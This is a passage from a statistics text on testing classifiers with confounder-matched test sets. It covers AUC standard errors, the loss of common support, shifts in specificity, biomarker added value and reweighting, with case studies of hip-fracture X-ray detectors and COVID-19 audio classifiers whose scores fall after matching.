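A stratum can have too few negatives even when matching uses only two variables and there are plenty of negatives overall. In *Association of area- and volumetric-mammographic density and breast cancer risk*, researchers wanted four controls for each of 488 women with breast cancer, all of the patient's ethnicity and within five years of her age. They found four for 82.2% of the patients and only one for 5.3%.

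### How precise an AUC is on a small set

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC that needs only the AUC itself, A, and the numbers of positives, P, and negatives, N:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P · N)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. If the scores follow an exponential distribution in each class, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions give nearly the same standard error. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with a calculation from the individual scores for 40 sets of molecules. The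 two agreed closely and differed most in sets with only 8 and 16 positives.

For an AUC of 0.62, Q₁ is 0.449 and Q₂ is 0.475. A matched set of 907 pairs, the size Coppock and colleagues used to test their audio classifiers, gives a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) of ±0.026. A set of 79 pairs, the number of age-matched pairs of eyes in Sharma's study, gives a margin of ±0.087, so the true AUC could plausibly lie between 0.53 and 0.71.

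Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. In the example with 200 positives, going from 192 pairs to 88 widens the margin from ±0.056 to ±0.083. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, which uses the formula to combine results from many classifiers, warns that it may understate the uncertainty if some patients contribute several lesions.

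These margins matter most when a classifier seems to fail on the matched set. With 79 pairs and no real signal, the margin around 0.5 is ±0.090, so only an AUC above 0.59 would be statistically significant. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.55 would fall short of that threshold about four times in five, and one with a true AUC of 0.60 about two times in five. Detecting a true AUC of 0.55 with 80% probability would require about 520 pairs.

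The upper end of the interval is therefore more informative than the verdict "not significant". If a classifier scores an AUC of 0.52 on 79 pairs, its true AUC could be as high as 0.61, so the test doesn't settle whether the classifier is useful. The same score on 907 pairs makes a true AUC above 0.55 unlikely. Showing that performance fell after matching also takes many cases. Hanley and McNeil calculated that two separate test sets would each need 158 positives and 158 negatives to give even a one-sided test an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70.

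If positives are scarce but negatives are not, each positive can be matched with several negatives. The squared standard error has one part that shrinks as positives are added and another that shrinks as negatives are added, so extra negatives reduce only the second. For 79 positives and an AUC of 0.62, the margin is ±0.087 with one negative per positive, ±0.077 with two and ±0.072 with four. Using four negatives per positive narrows the margin about as much as increasing the number of pairs from 79 to 115. Adding more helps little, since even unlimited negatives would leave a margin of ±0.066. With very few positives, the multiplier 1.96 is too small, and for ten positives and many negatives it should be about 2.26.

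Scoring each positive only against its own partner also reduces precision. If A is the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher, its standard error is √(A(1 − A)/m) for m independent pairs, which gives a margin of ±0.107 for 79 pairs. Hanley and McNeil show the same loss with brain scans. A reader who rated 109 scans one by one gave as precise an AUC as about 200 scans would have given in separate pairs. Comparing each positive with all the negatives in its stratum recovers some of the lost precision without bringing back the pooling problem.

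### Cases without a counterpart

Common support is the range of confounder values at which both positive and negative cases exist. If the patients in a data set are aged 50 to 90 and the healthy volunteers are aged 20 to 70, common support runs from 50 to 70. Exact matching drops everyone outside that range, so the matched AUC does not measure performance on patients over 70, however many pairs are used.

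Dropping surplus cases within a stratum is less serious. Matching the UK data on symptoms discards 7,205 infected people with symptoms, but it picks them at random, so those who remain are still typical of that group and only precision is lost. A tester who reports how many cases matching removed should therefore say which were surplus and which had no possible partner.

Even within common support, matching changes the mix of cases, because it favours people who resemble the other class. *Preoperative breast MRI positively impacts surgical outcomes of needle biopsy–diagnosed pure DCIS*, a treatment comparison, matched patients who had an MRI scan before surgery with patients who did not, using eight characteristics. Matching reduced the groups from 507 and 498 patients to 309 each, and the mean ages changed from 56 and 59 to 57 in both groups. The paper says that its results apply to patients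 with overlapping characteristics, meaning those who could have ended up in either group.

This choice is defensible in a treatment study because these are the patients for whom the decision is open. It is similarly defensible in a test set if the classifier's users know the matching variables. Doctors, for example, need the most help with patients whose age and symptoms do not already suggest the answer.

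The negatives who remain after matching can be very unusual. In the UK data, 23% of all uninfected people had a symptom, compared with 93% of the uninfected people in the symptom-matched set. No screening programme would test a population like that matched set, in which half the people are infected and nearly all have symptoms.

### False alarms in cancer screening

Specificity is particularly sensitive to a change in the negatives. For a fixed threshold, it is an average over the values of the confounder:

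specificity = Σ P(Z=z | Y=0) · (specificity at z).

Suppose an audio test gives a negative result for 70% of uninfected people with symptoms and 95% of those without. With the same threshold, its specificity would be 72% on the symptom-matched set and 90% in a population where 20% of uninfected people have symptoms. The bias can also go the other way. In "anti-matching", which Considine describes, researchers deliberately pair each patient with a control from a different risk group, which makes the specificity of a real marker look higher.

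In *Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer*, Birks, Bankhead and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm that estimates the risk of bowel cancer from age, sex and a routine blood count. Using British general-practice records, they compared 5,141 people diagnosed 18 to 24 months after a blood test with 2,220,108 people without a diagnosis, and the AUC was 0.776. When they matched each diagnosed patient with 100 controls of the same sex and age whose blood test was in the same year, the AUC fell to 0.583.

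The matched AUC was still precise, because every patient stayed in the set. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.574 to 0.591, almost exactly as Hanley and McNeil's formula predicts. But matching changed the comparison group. On the algorithm's scale from 0 to 100, the average score of women without cancer rose from 48.3 to 71.5, compared with 75.4 for female patients. The average for men without cancer rose from 55.6 to 78.6, compared with 82.5 for male patients. Because the algorithm uses age, pooling patients of different ages probably lowered the matched AUC a little further.

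In the full data, the threshold that found half of the cancers had a specificity of 83%. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the same threshold would have a specificity of about 60% on the matched set. A health service that used the matched figure to plan follow-up examinations would expect more than twice as many false alarms as it would get.

Birks and colleagues conclude that most of the algorithm's predictive power comes from age, but they point out that age does help to find people at risk. Among patients tested in 2012, a strict threshold flagged 3,173 people, of whom 280 (8.8%) had a diagnosis within two years, compared with 0.4% of everyone in the analysis. A doctor deciding whom to examine would want to know this, and could not infer it from an AUC of 0.583.

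### A marker's own performance and what it adds

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the blood count contributes. The patients' mean age was 72.7 (standard deviation 10.5), and the others' was 60.5 (standard deviation 14.0). If both groups' ages followed bell curves, age alone would have an AUC of about 0.76. The algorithm's AUC was 0.776, so sex and the blood count apparently added only about 0.02. On the matched set, where age and sex can't help, the algorithm's AUC was 0.08 above chance. Treating that 0.08 as the blood count's contribution in the population would overstate it about fourfold.

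Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, studied this problem with simulations and data from a study on identifying critically ill patients. They found that standard analyses of matched data understated how well a biomarker predicts by itself and overstated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how much it improves a prediction based on known risk factors. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. The errors were especially large when the biomarker was strongly correlated with the matching factors.

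A small model of the same kind shows where these errors come from. Age and two markers, A and B, are normally distributed within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, patients are one standard deviation higher than healthy people on age and marker A, and 0.8 higher on marker B. Within each class, marker A has a correlation of 0.5 with age, and marker B is uncorrelated with age. The table gives the AUC of the best linear score in each case.

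| Information used | Whole population | Matched on age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Marker A | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Marker B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Age and marker A | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Age and marker B | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Matching selects older healthy people, who also have higher values of marker A because A rises with age. This removes half the difference in A between the classes, and the marker's AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.64. Marker B is unrelated to age within a class, so its AUC stays at 0.71, which is now higher than A's. The apparent gain in AUC from adding A to age grows from 0.03 to 0.16, because the AUC of age alone has dropped to 0.5.

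Whether the reversed ranking is wrong depends on how the marker will be used. A is the better choice for a single test used without any other information. If the patient's age is already known, B is better, because in the population it adds 0.06 to what age provides, while A adds 0.03. The matched set ranks the two markers correctly for this second use, but its estimates of how much each one adds are badly wrong.

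Biomarkers for heart disease often look promising in early matched studies and then add little in a cohort, which follows a whole group of people over time. Pencina (2012), in *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers*, thinks matching on age is part of the reason. Once a model has an AUC of about 0.8, even a fairly strong marker cannot raise it much. Age accounts for a large part of that 0.8, so a study that matches on age leaves far more room for improvement. A narrow study population can have a similar effect without any matching. Pencina mentions two papers that disagreed about whether similar biomarkers improved prediction. The participants' ages spanned about forty years in one study and four in the other.

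Matching can also understate added value. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested a breast cancer model on 4,377 Dutch women, of whom 163 developed the disease within ten years. They also repeatedly drew smaller sets, each made up of the 163 patients and 163 controls. They measured performance by the C-index, a version of the AUC for the order in which events happen. Adding genetic information to the model raised the C-index by 0.10 in the full cohort, by 0.07 in the small sets without further matching, and by 0.04 when the controls were matched on non-genetic risk.

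Part of this difference probably comes from the C-index, which also compares women who developed cancer early with women who developed it later. These comparisons make up at least a third of all comparisons in the small sets. If the genetic information hardly helps with them, a gain of 0.10 would shrink to about 0.07, which does not explain the further fall to 0.04. An ordinary AUC does not compare positives with each other, so the results of Fan and colleagues are the better guide for most classifiers.

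### Restoring the population

These findings are a strong argument against using a matched score to estimate performance in practice, but a weaker one against matching, because matched and population scores measure different things. Birks and colleagues needed both scores to show that their algorithm was useful and that most of its usefulness came from age. Coppock and colleagues also reported both.

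Not matching also introduces bias. Ngo and colleagues cite simulations by the statistician Norman Breslow in which the matching factor was associated with both the exposure and the disease. Matching biased the estimated association towards zero, but using a random sample of controls gave a larger error in the opposite direction.

A tester who knows how common each value of the matching variables is in the population can calculate a population score from matched data. For specificity, the tester uses the formula above, taking the specificity in each stratum from the matched set and the weights from the population data. In the audio example, 70% and 95% combine to 90% when people without symptoms get their population weight of 80%. That group includes only 446 uninfected people, so the corrected figure is less precise than the size of the whole set suggests. Fan and colleagues propose a correction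 for matched biomarker studies that also uses population data on the matching factors, and it removed the bias in their examples.

For the same purpose, Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues weighted each control by the inverse of her chance of selection, so that each control represented about 26 women on average. The C-index was 0.65 in the full cohort and 0.61 in the small sets without weights. With weights, it returned to 0.65, whether or not the controls were matched on risk.

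The weights also corrected the ratio of observed to predicted cancers, which was 1.69 in the cohort and 18.38 in the unweighted sets. A C-index of 0.61 is more likely to mislead readers than the ratio of 18.38, because it looks plausible and an eighteenfold underestimate of cancer does not.

Very close matching can make this correction impossible. *Breast cancer risk prediction in women aged 35–50 years* describes a cohort of 5,600 women from which researchers chose 496 controls. A woman's average chance of selection should have been about 10%, but among the controls it was 35%, because few women met the matching criteria for any given patient. A control who was almost certain to be selected represents hardly anyone but herself, and women who could not match any patient are not represented. The researchers concluded that the controls contained too little information about the full cohort.

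Weighting can also replace matching. With symptoms as the confounder in the UK data, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.62 would be about ±0.010 with one-to-one matching, ±0.008 with overlap weights and ±0.015 with inverse-probability weights.

A regression that adjusts scores for the confounder also keeps every case, and can produce estimates outside common support. But those estimates depend on the model being right where there are no data to check it. If all the healthy volunteers are under 70, a line fitted to their scores will still give an expected score for a healthy 85-year-old. That estimate will be wrong if scores rise faster after 70.

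### Recruiting with matching in mind

The most reliable remedy is to collect cases from a population that fits the classifier's intended use. *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* recommends choosing such a cohort and taking samples from everyone in it before anyone knows who will fall ill. The researchers later pick patients and controls at random and measure the biomarker without knowing which is which. This design gives a population score directly, and it prevents some confounders because everyone's samples were taken in the same way. If the researchers record the matching variables for the whole cohort, they can also draw a matched set from it.

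Matching at this stage can save money when each measurement is expensive. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case-control designs*, used simulations to study which members of a cohort should have a new biomarker measured. Matching controls to patients on the existing predictors made most estimates of the improvement in prediction more precise but some less precise, and the gain was smaller with more controls per patient. Modelling how the biomarker is distributed among controls helped considerably. But Janes and Pepe warn that matching greatly complicates estimating what a marker adds, so a study that aims to estimate this also needs the population data.

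Researchers who plan to match should recruit more people from the groups that limit the number of pairs. In the UK study, another 1,000 infected people from Test and Trace would have added no pairs to the set matched on recruitment route, while another 1,000 uninfected people from Test and Trace would have added 1,000 pairs, nearly doubling the set.

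## Two medical detectors before and after matching

Badgeley and colleagues built a program that detected fractures on hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. On a test set matched on the patients' characteristics and on how the hospital had handled each case, its AUC fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. In the UK audio study, matching lowered the AUC of the best COVID-19 classifier from 0.846 to 0.619. Much of the score in both studies depended on confounders, but the small part that the audio classifier kept after matching is hard to explain. Badgeley and colleagues also ran the same kind of test on a second hip-fracture detector, and its AUC did not fall.

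### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

The 23,602 X-rays came from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York between 2008 and 2016. Only 779 (3%) showed a fracture. The researchers trained the program on three quarters of the images, which included 572 with fractures, and tested it on the rest, which included 207. A text classifier labelled the images using only the radiologists' notes. An X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist reported an acute fracture anywhere in the image, and as negative if the radiologist mentioned none.

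Each X-ray came with 19 other variables. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described the hospital's handling of the case, including the scanner, the department, the priority of the order, the day of the week and the technician. Fifteen of the 19 were statistically significantly associated with fracture across the whole data set, and the other four were associated with it at that level in the X-rays from at least one scanner. Patients with fractures were more likely to have had a recent fall but less likely to report pain, probably because many people without a fracture have hip X-rays for long-standing pain.

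Models could detect all 19 variables from the image alone. Separate models predicted the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98 and the priority of the order with 0.79, compared with 0.78 for fracture. A regression that used only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the model that used the X-ray.

Badgeley and colleagues tested how much the fracture detector depended on such variables by scoring it on their three sets matched by Gower's distance and on a set with random negatives. Each set contained all 207 fractures and about as many negatives. The table gives the results, with the false alarms and detections from their preprint.

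| Test set | AUC (95% interval) | Fractures flagged | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,970 X-rays | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 74% | 26% |
| Random negatives | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 74% | 63% |

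The random set shows that a smaller test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives does not lower the AUC by itself. The last two columns show that the AUC fell on the matched set because the detector flagged more of the negatives. It flagged 26% of all negatives but 63% of those who resembled the fracture patients in age, symptoms, scanner and the other matched variables. The fractures are the same in every row and the threshold hardly moved, so it kept flagging about three quarters of them. The detector was mostly recognising the kind of patient who has a fracture and how the hospital treats such patients.

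Precision rose from 9% on the full set to 54% on the fully matched one, but only because half of the matched X-rays showed a fracture.

Matching on age and sex, the kind of variables used in the few earlier imaging studies that matched, made almost no difference, so a tester who had stopped there would have passed the detector. The AUC fell only when Badgeley and colleagues also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls. This step unintentionally equalised the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners. They suggest that the hospital sends patients with different symptoms to different places, which have different scanners. If so, the fall from 0.76 to 0.67 is partly due to the scanner, and the separate rows cannot show how much each group of variables contributed.

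### How firm the 0.52 is

The interval from 0.46 to 0.58 is too narrow. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives that interval for 411 independent images, but the 411 images in the fully matched set came from only 186 patients. In the worst case, if extra images of the same patient added no information, the interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.60. The detector may therefore have had a weak ability to find fractures, but this test was too small to reveal it.

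Pooling could also have hidden a weak signal, because the detector's scores varied strongly with the matched variables.

The study's other regressions give mixed evidence on whether the images add predictive information to the recorded variables. Adding the image features to the hospital variables left the AUC at 0.89, as one would expect if the images only duplicated the information about fracture in those variables. But adding them to the patient and hospital variables together raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggests that the images contained something more. That could be the fracture itself or a confounder nobody recorded. The regression with both groups of variables also did worse than the one with hospital variables alone, which is odd because it had more information. Differences of a few hundredths may reflect how well each regression fitted more than what the X-rays contain.

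Even at the top of the wider interval, most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.78 disappears after matching.

### A detector with few other options

The design of the program makes the result less surprising. Badgeley and colleagues used a network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs, rather than training one on X-rays from start to finish. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used the network to convert it into 2,048 numbers. They then reduced these to ten principal components, the ten combinations of those numbers that varied most across the X-rays, and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture from them.

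The X-rays differed most by scanner. Among the recorded variables, scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. A hip fracture can be a thin line in a small part of the image, so it adds little to the overall variation between images. A procedure that keeps only the largest differences is therefore likely to preserve information about the scanner but discard signs of the fracture. The researchers list shrinking the images and reducing them to components among the study's limitations, and explain that they wanted to train and compare many models quickly, not build the best one.

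The study is good evidence that a fracture detector can reach 0.78 almost entirely by using confounders, but weaker evidence that detectors usually do, because this one had lost much of the detail that a better detector would use.

Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor combining such a program's score with what the doctor already knows. They used naive Bayes, which treats the score and the patient variables as independent pieces of evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a regression that could account for the connection between them. It did worse because it can count the same fact twice, as a doctor would by raising the estimate for a patient's age when the program's score is already high because the patient is old. They argue that for a program that works without a doctor, it makes no difference whether its accuracy comes from the bone or from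 the patient's circumstances.

### A second detector that kept its score

*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported a far higher AUC of 0.994, using 53,278 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Badgeley and colleagues, including two of the Adelaide researchers, repeated the matching experiment on this detector's test results. Its AUC was 0.99 both with randomly chosen negatives (0.99 to 1.0) and with fully matched ones (0.98 to 1.0).

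The Adelaide test was easier in one respect, because the data recorded fewer variables and full matching therefore ruled out fewer shortcuts than in New York, where the detector had also looked sound until the researchers matched on more than age and sex. An unrecorded confounder could have kept the Adelaide score high, but to produce an AUC of 0.99 by itself, it would have to separate fractures from non-fractures almost perfectly. All the hospital variables at Mount Sinai together gave an AUC of only 0.89. An unmatched shortcut might account for the last 0.01 or 0.02 of the Adelaide score, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

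Badgeley and colleagues attribute the difference between the detectors to the data and to the way each team built its program:

| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures in the training data | 572 | about 5,000 |
| Source of the labels | Text classifier applied to radiologists' notes | Surgical records and reports, with repeated checks by a radiologist |
| Part of the image used | Whole X-ray | The hip joint only |
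| Image size | 299 × 299 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| Training | Regression on ten components | Whole network trained on X-rays |

The labels in Adelaide were initially about 95% correct. Gale and colleagues trained a network on them, had a radiologist review the X-rays that the network flagged as fractures but the labels marked as negative, corrected the labels and repeated the process. Most of the label errors were fractures that the records had missed, so reviewing these X-rays was a good way to find them. The radiologist checked only 7.4% of the cases, and the final test set labels were more than 99.9% correct.

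Cropping probably mattered too. A separate network located the neck of the thigh bone and cropped the X-ray to the area around it. Badgeley and colleagues point out that information about the scanner or the hospital can appear at the edge of an X-ray, outside the patient's body, and cropping removes it. Cropping also lets the detector process the hip in full detail.

Fractures were more strongly associated with the hospital variables at Mount Sinai than in Adelaide, perhaps because Mount Sinai's X-rays came from emergency, inpatient and outpatient departments, each with its own patients and machines. The Adelaide test set came only from the emergency department. Even among emergency patients, only 4% at Mount Sinai had a fracture, a third of the rate in Adelaide. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that more people with minor or chronic complaints go to emergency departments in the United States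 because they cannot afford care elsewhere.

The two detectors differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. Image size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Gale and colleagues also tried ready-made networks that needed smaller images, and those networks' AUC was only 0.035 lower. Those networks still had clean labels and many more fractures to learn from. Cropping the Mount Sinai X-rays, training a whole network on them and repeating the matched tests would be informative.

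### The Adelaide detector in California

A matched test within one hospital cannot show how well a detector will perform in another. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested the Adelaide detector on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, with an interval from 0.931 to 1.000. An association between scanner and fracture that existed only in Adelaide would not have helped the detector at Stanford, so the result supports the matched test's conclusion.

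The detector's threshold worked less well at Stanford. Before the test, the researchers had set the detector to report a fracture when its score exceeded 0.62. In Adelaide this threshold found 95.5% of fractures, but at Stanford it found only 75%, missing 10 of 40, even though the AUC was 0.980. To find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 12%. They conclude that the drop in sensitivity would have made the detector unusable at Stanford without a new threshold.

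Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also compared the detector with five radiologists on 400 Adelaide X-rays, half of them with fractures. The detector had an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists, and made 10 errors. A radiologist examined these errors and found that several involved bones deformed by other conditions, such as Paget's disease. The set had only six such X-rays, and the detector got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of all X-rays. It also missed a fracture in which the broken ends had moved far apart, which a human would be unlikely to miss. Six cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show a weakness unrelated to the confounders Badgeley and colleagues had matched on.

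### COVID-19 from a spoken sentence

In the UK audio study, Coppock and colleagues counted 93 papers, as of July 2022, that reported evidence for detecting COVID-19 from sound. The AUC or F1 was above 0.75 in 75 of them and above 0.90 in 44. Many of the data sets were small, relied on people to report their own test results, or had far more symptoms among infected people than uninfected people.

The UK Health Security Agency's data set included 67,842 people with PCR results, of whom 23,514 were infected. Participants joined between March 2021 and March 2022, either through Test and Trace or through the REACT-1 survey. Each person read out a sentence about an afternoon cream tea, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row.

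Coppock and colleagues wrote their analysis plan before testing anything and used three types of classifier. The simplest was a support vector machine, a standard method that drew a boundary between infected and uninfected people using 6,373 hand-designed measurements of sound. The second was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The third was a transformer, a type of neural network, which they had first trained on more than two million general audio clips. The transformer did best on a random split, and the spoken sentence was more informative than the coughs or breaths. The table shows the transformer's AUC for the sentence.

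| Training data | Test data | Infected and uninfected people in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Random split | 3,514 and 6,663 | 0.846 |
| Standard | Designed | 3,820 and 7,301 | 0.800 |
| Standard | Matched | 907 and 907 | 0.619 |
| Standard | Later participants | 10,315 and 20,509 | 0.818 |
| Standard | Later participants, matched | 2,098 and 2,098 | 0.621 |
| Matched | Designed | 3,820 and 7,301 | 0.760 |
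| Matched | Matched | 907 and 907 | 0.635 |
| Matched | Later participants | 10,315 and 20,509 | 0.732 |
| Matched | Later participants, matched | 2,098 and 2,098 | 0.604 |

To make the designed test set hard, the researchers included places, first languages and ethnic groups that were absent from the training data, and more of the rare combinations, such as infected older people. The later test set contained only participants who joined after 29 November 2021. The AUC stayed at 0.80 or above on both sets, so neither revealed the problem. It fell to about 0.62 only when the researchers matched people on recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma.

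The fairer comparison is between 0.800 and 0.619, because both scores come from the same trained classifier and the matched people are a subset of the designed test set. Summaries of the study usually compare 0.846 with 0.619, but those scores differ in training data as well as test data. By the fairer measure, matching lowers the score by 0.18, many times more than chance could produce with 907 pairs.

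Matching lowered the transformer's AUC even more on cough recordings. On three coughs, it fell from 0.809 on the random split to 0.577 on the matched set, and on a single cough it fell from 0.790 to 0.561. Coughs did worse than speech, which is curious because the early papers were looking for a distinctive COVID-19 cough. A spoken sentence contains more information about a person's throat and nose, but also more about the speaker and the room, so the better result on speech doesn't show whether the remaining signal is real.

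The convolutional network also estimated its own uncertainty. On the random split, its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.93 when the researchers kept only the most certain predictions. On the matched split, its certainty was a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. A developer with only the random split could easily have taken this increase in accuracy as further evidence that the method worked.

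### Training on matched data

If a classifier learns a shortcut from its training data, matching those data might push it towards the real signal. Coppock and colleagues formed 2,599 matched pairs from the training data and retrained the transformer on them. Its AUC did not improve consistently on the matched test sets, rising from 0.619 to 0.635 on the first and falling from 0.621 to 0.604 on the later one. On the two unmatched test sets, its AUC fell by 0.04 and 0.09, as would be expected if it relied less on symptoms but had learned little to replace them. It also had only a fifth as many people to learn from.

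The training data was matched on age and symptoms but not on recruitment route. The route completely determined the label in the data left for training, so matching on it would have produced no pairs. A classifier could therefore still learn any audible difference between volunteers recruited by different routes, which would not help it on the matched test set. As a result, the 0.635 does not show how well a classifier would do after training on data free of the known confounders.

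### 907 pairs or 984

Pigoli and colleagues report 984 pairs in the matched test set, while Coppock and colleagues report 907 in both the preprint and the published article. Both papers start from the same 11,121 test submissions and list the same nine matching variables, but neither explains the difference.

The random choice of partners cannot explain the discrepancy, because it affects who enters the set but not how many. The records or the definitions must have changed, such as where each age band begins. The published AUC of 0.619 is for the 907 pairs. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result. Both papers report an AUC of 0.60, after rounding, for the support vector machine on the spoken sentence.

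### Audio against a questionnaire

On the test set that Coppock and colleagues built to resemble the general population, the AUC was 0.733 for audio (95% interval 0.717–0.748), 0.757 for symptoms and demographic data (0.743–0.771) and 0.787 for all three combined (0.772–0.801). Questionnaire data also gave a higher AUC than audio in another group's data, where a symptom classifier had an AUC of 0.79 and the researchers' audio classifier had 0.68 on a similar simulated population.

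The gain of 0.03 from adding audio is statistically clear, but it may not all come from the disease. The researchers set the shares of people with symptoms and balanced age and gender in this set, but not recruitment route. If people from Test and Trace sound different for reasons unrelated to the infection, the audio classifier could have used that difference, and the questionnaire had no question about it.

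To judge whether such a gain is worth having, Coppock and colleagues calculated the expected benefit of a test in infections prevented. If a negative result does not change anybody's behaviour, the benefit per person tested is

π · sensitivity · (R − ε) − (1 − π) · (1 − specificity) · ε,

where π is the share of people infected, R is the number of others whom an infected person would infect, and ε is the harm of isolating one person, measured on the same scale. The first term is the benefit of isolating infected people, and the second is the cost of isolating healthy ones.

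The rule "any symptom means infected" finds 65% of infected people and wrongly flags 20% of uninfected people. Suppose 2% of the population is infected and R is 1. If isolating one person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the rule's net benefit is equivalent to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 people tested. If isolation does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the rule does net harm equivalent to about 29 infections per 1,000. In that case, a useful test would need a sensitivity more than 12 times its false positive rate, so a rule that found half of the infected could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of the uninfected.

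The questionnaire alone had a higher expected benefit than the questionnaire with audio under some of the settings that Coppock and colleagues tried, and a lower one under others. The combination had the higher AUC, so the two ROC curves must cross, with the questionnaire better at some false positive rates. The researchers conclude that audio tests would be of little practical use compared with asking about symptoms, except in cases such as passive monitoring or when people have a reason to lie.

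### Where the remaining 0.62 could come from

On the matched test set, the audio classifier was better than chance, with an AUC interval from 0.594 to 0.644. Unlike the hip-fracture result, this result cannot be low merely because pooling masked a much better classifier. Coppock and colleagues calculated the AUC separately within the 88 largest strata of the two matched sets. In 84 of them the 95% interval included 0.62, about the share expected if the true AUC were 0.62 in every stratum. The strata are small and their intervals wide, so moderate differences between them remain possible. The result also applies mainly to people with symptoms. Only 7% of the matched people, or about 63 pairs, had none, so an AUC for them alone would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.10.

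Pigoli and colleagues used a regression as a confounder-only baseline, and it had an AUC of 0.89 on the designed set and 0.59 on the matched one. Their audio classifier, the support vector machine, had an AUC of 0.80 on a random split, 0.73 on the designed set and 0.60 on the matched one. Since the baseline reached 0.59 without audio, a score of 0.60 or 0.62 from audio is little evidence of a sound specific to the disease.

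The two classifiers need not use the same information, so the 0.03 difference between their scores does not show how much of the audio score is genuine. The questionnaire can cover a lost sense of taste, which a microphone cannot detect, while the recordings may contain the echo in a room. The regression could score 0.59 whether the signal in the audio is entirely genuine or entirely due to confounders.

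Coppock and colleagues mapped the transformer's internal representations in two dimensions, with similar recordings close together, to see what it had learned. In the designed test set, infected and uninfected people formed separate clusters, and much the same clusters separated people with and without a cough. To some extent, the clusters also followed recruitment route and age. In the matched set, they still followed cough, route and age but no longer followed infection. Coppock and colleagues infer that the network was using confounders and not the sound of COVID-19. The map supports this for the network's main distinctions, but a two-dimensional map can easily fail to show a signal as weak as the one behind an AUC of 0.62.

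They then tried two ways of estimating how much of the remaining score came from confounders that nobody had recorded.

#### Removing the cases that a weak model gets right

This analysis assumes that a sufficiently crude model cannot detect COVID-19 from sound, so when it gives the right answer, it must have used a confounder. The researchers made their models crude by giving them only a few principal components of the sound measurements, calculated from uninfected people's recordings. To decide how few components to allow, they used an easier task, telling coughs from laughter. A model with fewer than about 14 components could not do this well, so they assumed it could not detect COVID-19 either.

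They started with one component and added more, each time removing the people the weak model had classified correctly. At the cut-off of 14 components, the transformer's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) had fallen from 0.59 to 0.51, no better than chance. Removing the same number of people at random caused no comparable drop. On its face, this suggests that the whole signal came from confounders.

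But removing the cases that one model gets right lowers the score of any other model that tends to agree with it, whatever the reason for their agreement. For example, if the transformer classifies 594 of 1,000 people correctly, a weak model classifies 550 correctly, and their errors are unrelated, both are right about 327 people. Removing the 550 people the weak model gets right leaves 450, and the transformer is right about 267 of them, or 59%, as before. If both models instead respond to hoarseness, and are therefore both right about 365 people, the transformer is right about only 229 of the remaining 450, or 51%. This drop is the same whether hoarseness is a genuine sign of COVID-19 or only a shortcut.

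The score can fall even when the labels have no association with loudness or anything else. Suppose a coin toss decides each label, and two models both respond to loudness and so give the same answer for 70% of people. Each model is right half of the time. Among the people the first model gets wrong, the second is right only when it disagrees with the first, which happens 30% of the time, so its accuracy drops from 50% to 30%.

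The comparison with random removal does not help, because it only checks the effect of a smaller test set. Coppock and colleagues found that the transformer's score fell below chance when they continued past 14 components, and explain that only the cases the weak model had misclassified were left. The same selection already happens before the cut-off. A better check would apply the whole procedure to a task where the signal is known to be real and measure how far the score falls. Without such a check, the 0.51 is weak evidence of how much of the signal comes from confounders.

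#### Replacing infected people's recordings

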